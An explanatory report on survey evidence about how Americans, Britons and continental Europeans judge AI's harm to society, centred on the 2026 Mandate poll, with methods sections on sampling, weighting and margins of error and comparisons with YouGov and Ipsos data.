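# American and European Views of Harm from AI: The 2026 Mandate Survey and the Evidence Around It

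## How polls compare what countries think of AI

The polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven countries in continental Europe. Half of the Americans and 46 per cent of the Britons said that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society are already negative, compared with 35 per cent across the continental countries. The sociologist Tibor Dessewffy reported the results in *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, published by Social Europe in September 2026.

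A gap like that may reflect real differences in public opinion. It may also come, in part, from how the pollster found its respondents, what exactly it asked them, or how it combined the results from seven countries into one number. The same doubts apply to every international poll on AI, and a few terms from survey research help to resolve them.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

Pollsters cannot question a whole country, so they question a sample. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Because selection is random, pollsters can use probability theory to calculate how much the sample is likely to differ from the population.

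American pollsters often draw their samples from lists of addresses. Pew Research Center, a research institute in Washington, describes its procedure in the methods notes to *How People Around the World View AI*, its spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. It posts letters to a random selection of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90 to 98 per cent of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. Members then answer questionnaires from time to time, nearly all of them online. The response rate for Pew's March 2025 survey was 3 per cent, after accounting for people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. Although Pew knows each address's chance of being sent a letter, it doesn't know how likely the person who opens it is to agree, so the sample is random only at the start.

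People join an opt-in panel by signing up, for example through a social media advertisement or a website that offers rewards for taking surveys, and the pollster draws its sample from those who joined. The method is common in research on AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of mostly academic studies from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 studies whose sampling they could classify, only 18 per cent used random samples, while 43 per cent recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

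In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave one questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three random-sample panels and three opt-in sources. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares their answers with official figures on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. The random-sample panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Careless or dishonest answers seem to account for much of this. Of the opt-in respondents, 8 per cent said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2 per cent on the random-sample panels. However, the random-sample panels attract public-spirited people, and they overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. The opt-in samples were more accurate on that one measure.

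Some analysts exclude opt-in polls altogether. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, used only random-sample surveys and cited, as a warning, an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed. But applying this rule to international polling would exclude much of the evidence, and Pew's test concerned facts in one country. Nobody can run the same test on opinions about AI, because there is no official count of people who think AI is harmful.

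When polls compare countries, the size of an error matters less than whether it is the same in every country. If volunteers everywhere were five points too friendly to AI, the gap between any two countries would still be correct. The error is more likely to differ between countries when the полling methods differ. In the AI survey that Ipsos and Google published in 2026, the American respondents came from a random-sample panel, while those abroad came from opt-in panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. Some of any difference between Americans and the rest could therefore be due to how respondents were recruited.

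### Weighting

In any poll, some groups answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. Suppose that graduates are half of a sample but only 30 per cent of the adult population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.6 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.4. If 30 per cent of the graduates and 50 per cent of the non-graduates call AI harmful, the raw result is 40 per cent and the weighted result is 44 per cent.

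Weighting corrects only for characteristics the pollster measured. If graduates who join survey panels like new technology more than other graduates do, counting each of them as 0.6 of a person doesn't correct for that difference. This is a particular concern in polls about AI, because people who answer online questionnaires for small rewards are probably more comfortable with computers than other people. Pew weighted all six samples in its 2021 test the same way, and the opt-in samples still had twice the error of the others.

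### The margin of error

A random sample will differ somewhat from the population by luck alone. The margin of error is the usual measure of how much:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave a certain answer, as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent, which means that if a pollster ran the same survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure.

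If 400 people in a random sample of 1,000 own a bicycle, then p is 0.4, p(1 − p) is 0.24, and 0.24 divided by 1,000 is 0.00024. The square root of that is about 0.0155, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The true share of bicycle owners is therefore probably between 37 and 43 per cent. Because n is under a square root, the pollster would need four times as many people, or 4,000, to halve the margin.

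Small groups within a sample have much wider margins of error than the full sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* gives the example of a 1,067-person sample with a margin of 3 percentage points, where a subgroup of 160 has a margin of 8. Claims about young women in one country, or left-wing voters in another, often rest on groups of about that size.

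To compare two countries one needs the margin for the difference between them, which is larger than the margin for either. The calculation adds the two samples' terms under the root:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

With 1,000 people in each country and opinion about evenly split in both, this threshold is 4.4 points. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) rounds to the nearest half point and gives 4.5. A gap of 15 points is far larger, so sampling error is a poor explanation for it when the samples are of ordinary size. A gap of three or four points, for example between France and Germany, may be due to sampling error alone.

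These formulas give the minimum margin of error. Weighting widens the margin, because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. For the 3,605 Americans in Pew's survey of March 2025, the formula gives at most 1.6 points; Pew, which allows for the weighting, reports 1.9. Many published polls do not allow for weighting, according to Langer Research Associates, an American polling firm, and so look more precise than they are. The margin also does not cover errors from people who cannot be reached, people who refuse, or badly worded questions. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, checked 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 against the certified results and found that about 23 per cent missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5 per cent expected from chance alone. That rate does not carry over to AI polls, because election polls have problems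 of their own, such as guessing who will vote, but it does show how much error can come from outside the formula.

The formula for the margin of sampling error has no basis in an opt-in panel, because nobody knows each person's chance of being selected. ABC News holds that such polls have no margin of sampling error. Pollsters who report one anyway are assuming that the volunteers, once weighted, behave like a random sample.

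### Four kinds of question

Polls reported under similar headlines ("public sours on AI") often measure different things. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Ipsos asked Americans whether AI's impact on society today was negative, positive or mixed. The Mandate question is also about present harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania instead asked, in early 2026, about the impact people expected AI to have on the United States over the next decade. Pew has long asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

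Four polls could count the same person as an optimist, a pessimist, someone in the middle and someone with no opinion, without her changing her mind. Karin, a hypothetical bookkeeper of 52, says that AI's effects on society today are positive, because a chatbot drafts her letters and the local clinic reads scans faster than it used to. She expects offices like hers to need far fewer people in ten years, so she says that its future effects will be negative. Asked how AI makes her feel, she says she is as worried as she is excited, because her own work has become more interesting but her daughter has just started in accounts. Asked whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, she would have to weigh earlier cancer diagnoses against lost jobs, and she says she doesn't know.

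Real respondents draw the same distinctions. Before adding AI to its 2026 survey of more than 140 countries, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a woman in India answered "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant was not very worried personally but feared for the jobs of people early in their careers, and another Indian participant thought AI was dangerous now but might be better later. Gallup dropped the either-or question and instead asked whether people felt each emotion. The interviews show that a forced choice hides such mixed views, but 48 are too few to show how common those views are.

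It is safer to compare countries' answers to the same question than their answers to different ones. If 45 per cent of people in one country report harm from AI now and 45 per cent in another report worry about it, the equal percentages don't show that the two publics agree.

### Middle answers and net scores

Many questions offer a middle answer, such as "neither", "equally" or "neutral", and many people choose it. In a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 43 per cent of British adults thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28 per cent saw more risks and 14 per cent saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would make it seem that pessimists had a two-to-one majority.

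People may choose a middle answer because it is their considered view or because they would rather not take a side. "Don't know" means something different, and a report that combines the two hides the difference between people who have weighed the matter and people who have not. However, only 11 per cent of the survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had a "don't know" option.

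The share of negative answers can mislead when people in one country choose the middle answer more readily than people in another. Suppose that in country A 48 per cent call AI harmful, 32 per cent call it beneficial and 20 per cent choose the middle, while in country B the figures are 30, 20 and 50. The share calling AI harmful differs by 18 points, yet in both countries 60 per cent of those who took a side are negative. The two publics still differ, but because more people in B are uncommitted, not because they like AI better.

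The net score is meant to correct for this by subtracting the negative percentage from the positive one. Country A has a net score of −16 and country B has −10, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6. The British survey gives 14 minus 28, or −14. A net score uses both ends of the scale, but it doesn't show how many people are in the middle. A country split 43 to 57 with nobody undecided would also score −14, though its politics would be very different from Britain's. Net scores are also less precise than the percentages used to calculate them. A sample that by chance includes too many people with negative views may also include too few with positive ones, so the margin of error on a net score is nearly twice that of a single percentage when few people choose the middle, and somewhat less than twice when many do.

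### One figure for several countries

A European average depends on how much weight each country gets. Suppose 40 per cent of adults call AI harmful in a country with 80 million adults, and 20 per cent do in a country with 10 million. Counting the countries equally gives an average of 30 per cent, which describes the typical country. Weighting them by population gives 38 per cent, or 34 million people out of 90 million, which describes the typical person. Both averages are correct, but the choice can move the result by several points in a survey that includes both Germany and Hungary, because Germany has more than eight times as many people.

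If a pollster pools all the interviews, each country counts in proportion to its sample size. For its 25 countries, Pew Research Center instead uses the median, which is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked. One extreme country has little effect on the median, but Pew calculates it separately for each answer, so the medians for a question may not add up to 100.

Any of these methods can produce an average that matches none of the countries in it. In the example, the equal average of 30 per cent is ten points from both countries' figures. A third country at 35 per cent would be more negative than the average but less negative than the country at 40 per cent.

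## The Mandate survey behind the headline

The Mandate survey's 35 per cent for continental Europe is an average of this kind. It combines seven countries, and Dessewffy does not give separate figures for them. His article is a short opinion piece, so readers have to get many of the details they would want about the poll from other information about the pollster or from arithmetic.

### Mandate and Dessewffy

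Dessewffy directs the Digital Sociology Research Center at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. He is also a council member of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, according to Social Europe's author page *Tibor Dessewffy*. He wrote his article partly for the European left, which he urges not to import an American and British quarrel over AI.

Mandate, also known as Mandate Research, polls voters in several countries at once and tests political messages on them. Imogen Learmonth leads its work on cross-country trends in opinion and voting. Her work aims to help combat authoritarianism, according to the Green European Journal's author note *Imogen Learmonth*. In April 2026 she described some results from Mandate's August 2025 survey of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in the Green European Journal's *Polanski, Mamdani,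 and the Others*. Asked what makes an economy successful, 34 per cent of voters chose the ability to fund good public services, 33 per cent chose secure employment and only 16 per cent chose global leadership in technology. Mandate also tested rival messages about the cost of living, and the one that set working people against billionaires had a net approval above 50 per cent in every country. Learmonth concluded that left-wing parties had an opening.

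In April 2026, Mandate and Stratega Research jointly polled 1,001 Hungarian adults online. ECFR published the data, and Transitions' *Magyar's Mandate* reports the poll. Mandate therefore has experience polling European electorates. At least one senior member of its staff also argues a political case from the results, which is a reason to want to see the questionnaire. It does not make the figures wrong, since campaigners need accurate polls as much as anyone does.

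### What the survey found

Dessewffy names eight of the nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Hungary and Spain. The ninth, a continental country, is unnamed.

His main result concerns present harm, with Americans at 50 per cent, Britons at 46 and continental Europeans at 35. He also reports that many people on the continent took no side on AI's merits. The share who gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know was 41 per cent in Germany, 43 in Poland, 44 in France, and 45 in Hungary and Italy. The order of the five countries means little, because chance alone could produce most of the differences between them.

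Dessewffy calls the divide geographical rather than ideological because left-wing voters were much more hostile to AI in the United States and Britain than in Hungary, Poland or Spain. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries.

### What the article leaves out

Social Europe published the results without the exact question wording, the interview dates, the recruitment method, or the names of any sponsor and the seventh continental country. Dessewffy refers readers to a fuller summary in Hungarian on his research centre's website. That summary dates from 5 August 2026, so Mandate must have finished interviewing by then.

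The most serious omission is the wording of the question. A question that allowed only "positive", "negative" and "don't know" would probably produce more negative answers than one that also allowed "both equally". Translation may also have affected the results, because Americans and Britons, who gave the high figures, presumably answered the same English text, while people on the continent, who gave the low one, answered in half a dozen other languages. One loose translation could not lower an average of seven countries by much, but if the English phrase drew negative answers more readily than its usual equivalents, that could account for part of the gap.

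Without dates, readers cannot tell whether Mandate surveyed all nine countries in the same weeks, or whether one of them had just had a run of bad news. Mandate ran its Hungarian poll online, so it likely drew respondents from opt-in panels for this survey too, but Dessewffy does not say. If the survey had a sponsor, the sponsor may have chosen the subjects or the phrasing.

The unnamed country could be Romania or Sweden, both of which Mandate polled in August 2025, or another country. Its identity matters because one country in seven can noticeably shift an average. If Mandate counted the countries equally, the six named countries would average 37.5 per cent with the unnamed one at 20 per cent, and 32.5 per cent with it at 50 per cent. The gap between the Americans and the six named countries could then range from 12.5 to 17.5 points.

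Readers also cannot tell whether the results were similar across the seven countries. In Germany, 59 per cent of respondents took a side on AI's merits. If that was the same question as the one about harm, 46 of those 59 percentage points would have to be negative for Germany to match Britain, which would be lopsided but possible.

Other pollsters routinely publish these details. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) gives the dates of the University of Massachusetts Lowell's October poll, the number of people YouGov interviewed (1,045, matched down to a sample of 1,000) and the characteristics used for weighting. It also includes the questions and a margin of error that accounts for the weighting. Dessewffy's article doesn't give enough detail to check Mandate's work in the same way.

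### How much could be chance

Dessewffy does not give the size of each national sample, so calculating any margin of error requires assuming one. If Mandate divided its nearly 14,000 interviews equally, it interviewed about 1,556 people in each country and about 10,892 in the seven continental countries combined.

The formula for comparing two groups has one term for each group. The American term is 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,556, or 0.000161. The continental term is 0.35 × 0.65 / 10,892, or 0.000021. Their sum is 0.000182, and its square root is about 0.0135. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.026. The margin on the 15-point gap is therefore 2.6 points, and the true gap probably lies between 12.4 and 17.6 points.

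This treats the continental respondents as one large sample. If Mandate weighted the countries by population, a few big countries would count for more and the continental figure would be less precise. The effect on the gap's margin of error would be limited, because most of the uncertainty comes from the much smaller American sample. Even if the continental figure depended on a single country's 1,556 respondents, the margin would be at most 3.5 points.

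The difference between the United States and Britain is much less certain. With 1,556 people interviewed in each country, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.5 points. If Mandate had interviewed fewer than about 1,200 people in each country, that range would have included zero.

Weighting widens these ranges. Statisticians measure its effect on the variance, and the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance. If weighting doubles the variance, the margin grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

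| Comparison | Gap in points | Range by the simple formula | Range if weighting doubles the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and continental Europe | 15 | 12.4 to 17.6 | 11.3 to 18.7 |
| Britain and continental Europe | 11 | 8.4 to 13.6 | 7.3 to 14.7 |
| United States and Britain | 4 | 0.5 to 7.5 | −1.0 to 9.0 |

The gap between Americans and Britons fails even a milder test than doubling. For a sample of 1,000, the simple formula gives a margin of 3.1 points, but Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo report 3.84 after allowing for weighting and other features of their design, which implies a variance about 50% larger. The same increase in variance in the Mandate survey would raise the margin for the difference between the United States and Britain to 4.3 points, more than the gap itself. The variance would have to rise more than thirtyfold for the margin to exceed the 15-point gap.

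Dessewffy gives whole percentages, so rounding adds a little more doubt. A reported gap of 4 points could be anything from 3 to 5 before any sampling error, and a gap of 15 could be anything from 14 to 16.

If Mandate used opt-in panels, these ranges apply only to hypothetical random samples of the same size. The danger would then be a bias that differs between countries. In Pew's 2021 test, opt-in samples differed from official figures by an average of 5.8 points. If the American sample were 5.8 points too negative and the continental one 5.8 points too positive, the true gap would be 3.4 points instead of 15. Errors that large in opposite directions would be unlikely, but this kind of bias could exaggerate the gap far more than chance could, and a larger sample would not reduce the bias.

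The survey therefore gives fairly good evidence that Americans and Britons are both more negative than continental Europeans as a group, but almost no evidence that Americans are more negative than Britons.

### Whether Americans are "far more likely" to see harm

Americans were 43 per cent more likely than continental Europeans to say that AI is doing harm (50 per cent against 35 per cent, a ratio of 1.43). Britons were 31 per cent more likely than continental Europeans to say so. On the same assumptions as before, and allowing for sampling error, the American ratio is between about 1.35 and 1.51.

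The gap between Americans and continental Europeans is 15 percentage points whether one compares those who called AI's effects negative or those who did not, but it sounds larger in the first comparison. Half of the Americans called the effects negative, compared with 35 per cent of the continental Europeans, so the American share was about 1.4 times the European one. Among those who did not, the shares were 50 and 65 per cent, so the European share was 1.3 times the American one.

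Another way to judge the size of the gap is to pair American and continental European respondents at random. In about 33 per cent of pairs, the American would call AI's effects negative and the European would not. In about 18 per cent, only the European would call them negative, and in the remaining half, both or neither would. Nationality is therefore only a weak predictor of a person's answer.

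A gap of 15 points is large for two groups of rich democracies, and "clearly more likely" would describe it fairly. "Far more likely" suggests that the typical American and the typical European hold opposite views, which the figures don't show.

### The undecided Europeans

Dessewffy argues that continental Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than the people who write about it. He says they use the technology, see its benefits and want rules for it. He bases this partly on the large shares of neutral answers, and cautions that less scepticism does not amount to enthusiasm.

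If the neutral and negative answers come from the same question, an estimated 21 per cent of people on the continent were positive, since the five neutral shares average 43.6 per cent and 35 per cent of people were negative. Of the 56 per cent who took a side, about six in ten were negative. The net score is −14. On this reading, continental Europeans are less negative than Americans but not favourable to AI.

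The estimate applies an average from five countries to a total for seven, because Dessewffy gives no neutral share for Spain or the unnamed country. This makes little difference to the balance of opinion. Even if nobody in those two countries had given a neutral answer, the average neutral share across the seven, counting each equally, would be 31 per cent. That would leave 34 per cent positive, slightly fewer than the 35 per cent negative.

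It matters more whether Mandate asked one question or two. Dessewffy describes the negative answers as views of AI's effects on society and the neutral ones as views of its merits. These may be two descriptions of one question, or they may be separate questions. A person can be unsure whether AI is good in general but quite sure that it has done harm so far, so if there were two questions, the subtraction is invalid and the article contains no basis for estimating the positive share.

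Dessewffy also contrasts the undecided continent with English-speaking publics that have already made up their minds, but he does not give the neutral shares for the United States and Britain needed to support this. Other surveys suggest that plenty of people there are undecided too. Roser notes that 37 per cent of Americans chose a middle answer when Pew offered one. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports neutral shares of between 33 and 40 per cent in every country it covers, including the English-speaking ones. These questions differ from Mandate's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they do not support the idea that indecision is peculiar to the continent.

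The meaning of the 15-point gap also depends on the missing American figure. If 19 per cent of Americans were neutral or didn't know, the 50 per cent who were negative would be about six in ten of those who took a side, the same proportion as in Europe. The whole gap would then come from Europeans' greater reluctance to choose. If instead 35 per cent of Americans were undecided, which is closer to what the other surveys found, only 15 per cent would be positive. More than three-quarters of the Americans who took a side would then be negative, a clearly higher proportion than in Europe. So the more of the gap Dessewffy's contrast between decided and undecided publics explains, the less of it can support his claim that Americans are more hostile.

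Dessewffy's figures don't show whether the undecided are pragmatic, because he combines neutral answers with "don't know", which puts pragmatists together with people who have never thought about AI. He also describes the continental publics as not having formed a view, which hardly fits pragmatists.

He gives few numbers to support the rest of his case that the public is pragmatic. He reports that 65 per cent of Spaniards use an AI chatbot every week, but gives no weekly figure for any other continental country, and Spain is one of the two countries without a reported neutral share. He also says, without percentages, that people see AI's benefits and want regulation. Both statements may well be true, and someone can use a chatbot every day and still consistently think that AI is bad for society. But in the figures he prints, many people are undecided and the rest lean negative, and calling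 this public "pragmatic" is his interpretation.

### Dessewffy's explanations

Dessewffy offers several reasons why Americans and Britons are more negative. He presents them as an interpretation of the national differences and does not report whether the people affected by each cause were the ones who saw harm.

Dessewffy first notes that Europe is not leading the race to build the most advanced AI systems, so the infrastructure behind that race is less visible there. In the United States, the huge data centres that train and run AI models have met local opposition, and 63 per cent of Americans in the Mandate survey said that one next door would be bad news. In the European countries, the share was between a third and a half of that, or roughly 21 to 32 per cent. Dessewffy suggests that people become more hostile to AI when its downsides reach their neighbourhood.

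His argument about jobs is similar. He holds that the wave of layoffs attributed to AI has not yet begun in Europe, so the technology's harms are still hypothetical for most Europeans. People may accept AI more easily while job losses are only a possibility.

If these two explanations are right, opinion on the continent should become more negative as data centres and layoffs spread. Dessewffy seems to expect something similar, since he writes that Europe has limited time before its publics make up their minds. He wants governments to use that time to write rules.

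Only 37 per cent of Britons and 47 per cent of Americans told Mandate that they use a chatbot every week, well below the Spanish figure. Dessewffy takes the low figures as a sign of scepticism, believing that people there have heard a great deal about AI and that many have decided not to use it. He thinks it unlikely that Britons and Americans dislike AI because they don't know it, given how much attention it gets in their politics and news.

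## YouGov and Ipsos: English-speaking countries against continental Europe

In August 2025, about a year before Dessewffy's article appeared, the polling company YouGov asked members of its own opt-in panels in nine Western countries what they thought of AI. The countries were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The poll is the closest earlier test of the Mandate result, and it includes two English-speaking countries that Mandate did not poll.

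### YouGov's nine-country poll

YouGov found that overall attitudes to AI differed most between Spain and both Britain and the United States. In Britain and the United States, 38 or 39 per cent of respondents were negative and 25 per cent were positive. In Spain, 21 per cent were negative and 37 per cent were positive. The other six countries fell in between.

The two groups differed more clearly when YouGov asked whether AI would bring more benefits or more drawbacks. In the English-speaking countries, 31 to 36 per cent expected more drawbacks, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the continent. The country figures, given in a later YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, were 36 per cent for the United States and 31 per cent for Britain, and the five continental countries averaged 21 per cent. Americans were therefore 15 points above the continental average and Britons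 10 points above it, almost the same as the gaps of 15 and 11 points that Mandate reported. Some of that agreement must be chance, because YouGov's question was not limited to harm already done and its continental countries did not include Poland or Hungary.

However, some countries in different groups gave similar answers. In France, 31 per cent expected more benefits and 27 per cent more drawbacks, while in both Britain and Canada 28 per cent expected more benefits and 31 per cent more drawbacks. Differences that small could be due to chance. France's net score was 7 points above Britain's and 27 points below Spain's, so the French were much closer to the British than to the Spanish on this question.

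Between 45 and 66 per cent of people in each country thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and no more than 14 per cent in any country expected a net gain. Britain and Australia were the most pessimistic, both at 66 per cent. When YouGov asked people in work about their future careers, 33 to 36 per cent in the English-speaking countries were worried, compared with 21 to 28 per cent on the continent. Among adults under 30, the ranges were 40 to 49 per cent in the English-speaking countries and 23 to 38 per cent on the continent. The United States was the only country where clearly more young adults were worried than not, by 10 points.

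The split disappeared when workers were asked about their current jobs. Only 16 to 27 per cent in each country were worried about them, and the English-speaking countries were scattered through the ranking. This fits poorly with one of Dessewffy's explanations, that layoffs turned Americans and Britons against AI. If that were so, one would expect workers there to fear for their own jobs more than workers in Germany or Spain did, but in August 2025 they did not consistently do so. The explanation could still hold if people were angry about layoffs that happened to others.

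YouGov also asked about AI's impact so far in 17 areas of life. On balance, people in all nine countries were positive about its effect on healthcare, with net scores from +21 to +50, and on the convenience of everyday tasks. They were negative about its effect on news, older people, dating and democracy. The countries differed most on job security. Britain had a net score of −56, while Spain was at +10 and Italy at +6, even though more Italians expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. The next largest difference was on creative culture, with Britain at −25, Italy at +17 and Spain at +30.

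Some large differences did not follow the language split. Germans gave AI a net score of +43 for its effect on transport, where no other country exceeded +26, and +39 for its effect on fighting crime, where no other country exceeded +14.

### Effects on society and the economy

English and colleagues added surveys from September and December 2025, bringing the total to almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. They asked about AI's impact on society in general, which makes this the YouGov question most like Mandate's. They also asked whether AI would help or hurt economic growth. The table gives net scores for both questions and for the August question on benefits and drawbacks. A dash means there is no score.

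| Country | Benefits against drawbacks | Effect on society | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −11 | −23 | −6 |
| Australia | −8 | −10 | −2 |
| Britain | −3 | −23 | −10 |
| Canada | −3 | −2 | +7 |
| France | +4 | −13 | −14 |
| Germany | +11 | −5 | +5 |
| Italy | +14 | +3 | +5 |
| Netherlands | – | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | – | +1 | +10 |
| Romania | – | +17 | +12 |
| Denmark | +28 | – | – |
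| Spain | +31 | +20 | +18 |

On society, the four English-speaking countries average about −15 and the seven continental ones about +4. But the United States and Britain account for most of that difference. Canada and Australia together average −6, about the same as Germany, and France is more negative than either of them. Mandate polled only two English-speaking countries, the United States and Britain, so its results could reflect something particular to those two.

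The United States and Britain also have identical scores on society, which supports the view that the 4-point difference between them in the Mandate survey is too small to mean much.

Answers to the economic question did not divide clearly by language. The French were the most pessimistic of all 11 publics, and Canadians were slightly more optimistic than Germans and Italians. The groups also overlapped on news and the media, where 57 per cent of Britons thought AI's impact had been negative, compared with 51 per cent in both Germany and Australia, 47 per cent in France and 44 per cent in Canada. Opinions differed more widely on democracy, which 41 per cent of Americans said AI had damaged in their country, compared with 21 per cent each of Danes and Spaniards.

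The same paper casts doubt on Dessewffy's argument in Social Europe that English-speaking publics use AI the least because they are sceptical of it. English and colleagues found weekly personal use at 37 per cent in the United States and Canada, compared with about a quarter in France, 35 per cent in Italy and Romania, 41 per cent in Spain and 43 per cent in the Netherlands. Britain does fit his account, at 23 per cent, and ignorance is an unlikely reason, since 65 per cent of Britons said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI. But the French gave nearly the same answers about their use and knowledge of AI, and they were less negative about its effect on society.

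Even in Britain, dislike of AI has not kept people from using it, and use and worry seem to have grown together. English and colleagues put the share of Britons using AI weekly, for work or personal tasks, at 33 per cent in 2025. By October 2026 it was half, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, which reports that concerns about privacy and trust did not seem to be stopping regular use. A month earlier, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* had reported rising worry, in a week of public warnings about the technology's risks.

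### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos, a market research company, has published its AI Monitor every year since 2022. The first edition covered 28 countries and the 2026 edition covered 32. Ipsos interviews people online. It repeats several questions each year, so readers can track how answers change.

In two of the questions, respondents say whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and whether they agree that these make them excited. They can agree with both statements or neither. In the 2025 survey of 23,216 people, Ipsos (2025) found that 65 per cent of Indians agreed with each statement, so at least 30 per cent agreed with both. In Japan, 29 per cent were nervous and 46 per cent excited, so at least a quarter agreed with neither.

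The next table shows the share of respondents who agreed that AI makes them nervous in each of the first four editions. For 2025, it also shows the share who were excited and the share who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The 2022 figures come from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The averages count each country equally.

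| Country | Nervous 2022 | Nervous 2023 | Nervous 2024 | Nervous 2025 | Excited 2025 | More benefits 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 38 | 42 |
| Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 37 | 43 |
| Canada | 49 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Australia | 51 | 69 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 47 |
| Average of the four | 50.5 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| France | 32 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 40 | 41 |
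| Germany | 37 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| Italy | 26 | 50 | 43 | 44 | 49 | 53 |
| Spain | 48 | 51 | 48 | 51 | 45 | 53 |
| Poland | 30 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Hungary | 31 | 46 | 44 | 55 | 44 | 48 |
| Netherlands | 36 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 39 | 43 |
| Average of the seven | 34.3 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 |

In all four years, every English-speaking country was more nervous than every continental one, although in 2022 Canada was only a point above Spain. The pattern holds when the other Western countries in the 2025 survey are included. Ireland was at 64 per cent, while Sweden was at 55 and Belgium and Switzerland were both at 50. A random ordering of these 15 countries would put the five English-speaking ones in the top five places only once in 3,003 times. That number exaggerates the strength of the evidence because neighbouring countries influence one another, but the pattern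 is hard to dismiss as chance.

English-speaking and continental countries differ less in how excited they are about AI. The continental average was 8 points higher than the English-speaking average in 2025, but Belgians (32 per cent) and Swedes (34 per cent) were less excited than Americans or Britons. On benefits and drawbacks the gap was only 5 points, but the French were slightly less favourable than the Americans.

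Nervousness is therefore a poor substitute for Mandate's question about harm. Australians were the most nervous nationality in the 2025 survey, yet more of them agreed (47 per cent) than disagreed (37 per cent) that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

### Whether the gap has widened

Ipsos interviewed people for its first edition in November and December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Nervousness was already 16 points higher in the English-speaking countries than in the continental ones. The gap was 17 points in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

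Those changes are small. If Ipsos divided its interviews equally among countries, sampling error alone could move the gap by about 3 points between one year and another. The 3-point fall from 2024 to 2025 is therefore about as large as chance could produce. More than a third of it came from Hungary, where nervousness rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

Ipsos (2024) reports that nervousness rose by 12 points between the first and second editions, and that it rose in every country with figures for both. The average increase was 14 or 15 points in the four English-speaking countries and 13 in the seven continental ones. Over the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent in Pew's surveys, cited in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. ChatGPT seems to have alarmed both groups about equally without changing the gap between them.

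The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI also rose between the 2022 and 2025 editions, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in both France and Australia, and 7 in the United States. The continental lead on this question fell from 7.5 points to 5. Neither question, then, shows any sign that the two groups grew apart up to 2025.

The gap already existed in late 2021, so the data centres and layoffs to which Dessewffy partly attributes the hostility of Americans and Britons cannot have created the unease behind it. Few people could have been thinking of either when they told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, and Ipsos had defined AI for them as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. Data centres and layoffs may since have turned that unease into a belief that AI is doing harm, which is what Mandate measured.

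Ipsos considered whether older populations were more nervous and found that age did not account for the differences. It also suggested that distrust of government might explain American nervousness, since only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest of the 30 countries. That may be right for the United States, but it does not work well as a general rule. The Japanese trusted their government almost as little, at 32 per cent, and were the least nervous of all. Trust was 49 per cent in both Ireland and Germany, yet the Irish were 18 points more nervous than the Germans.

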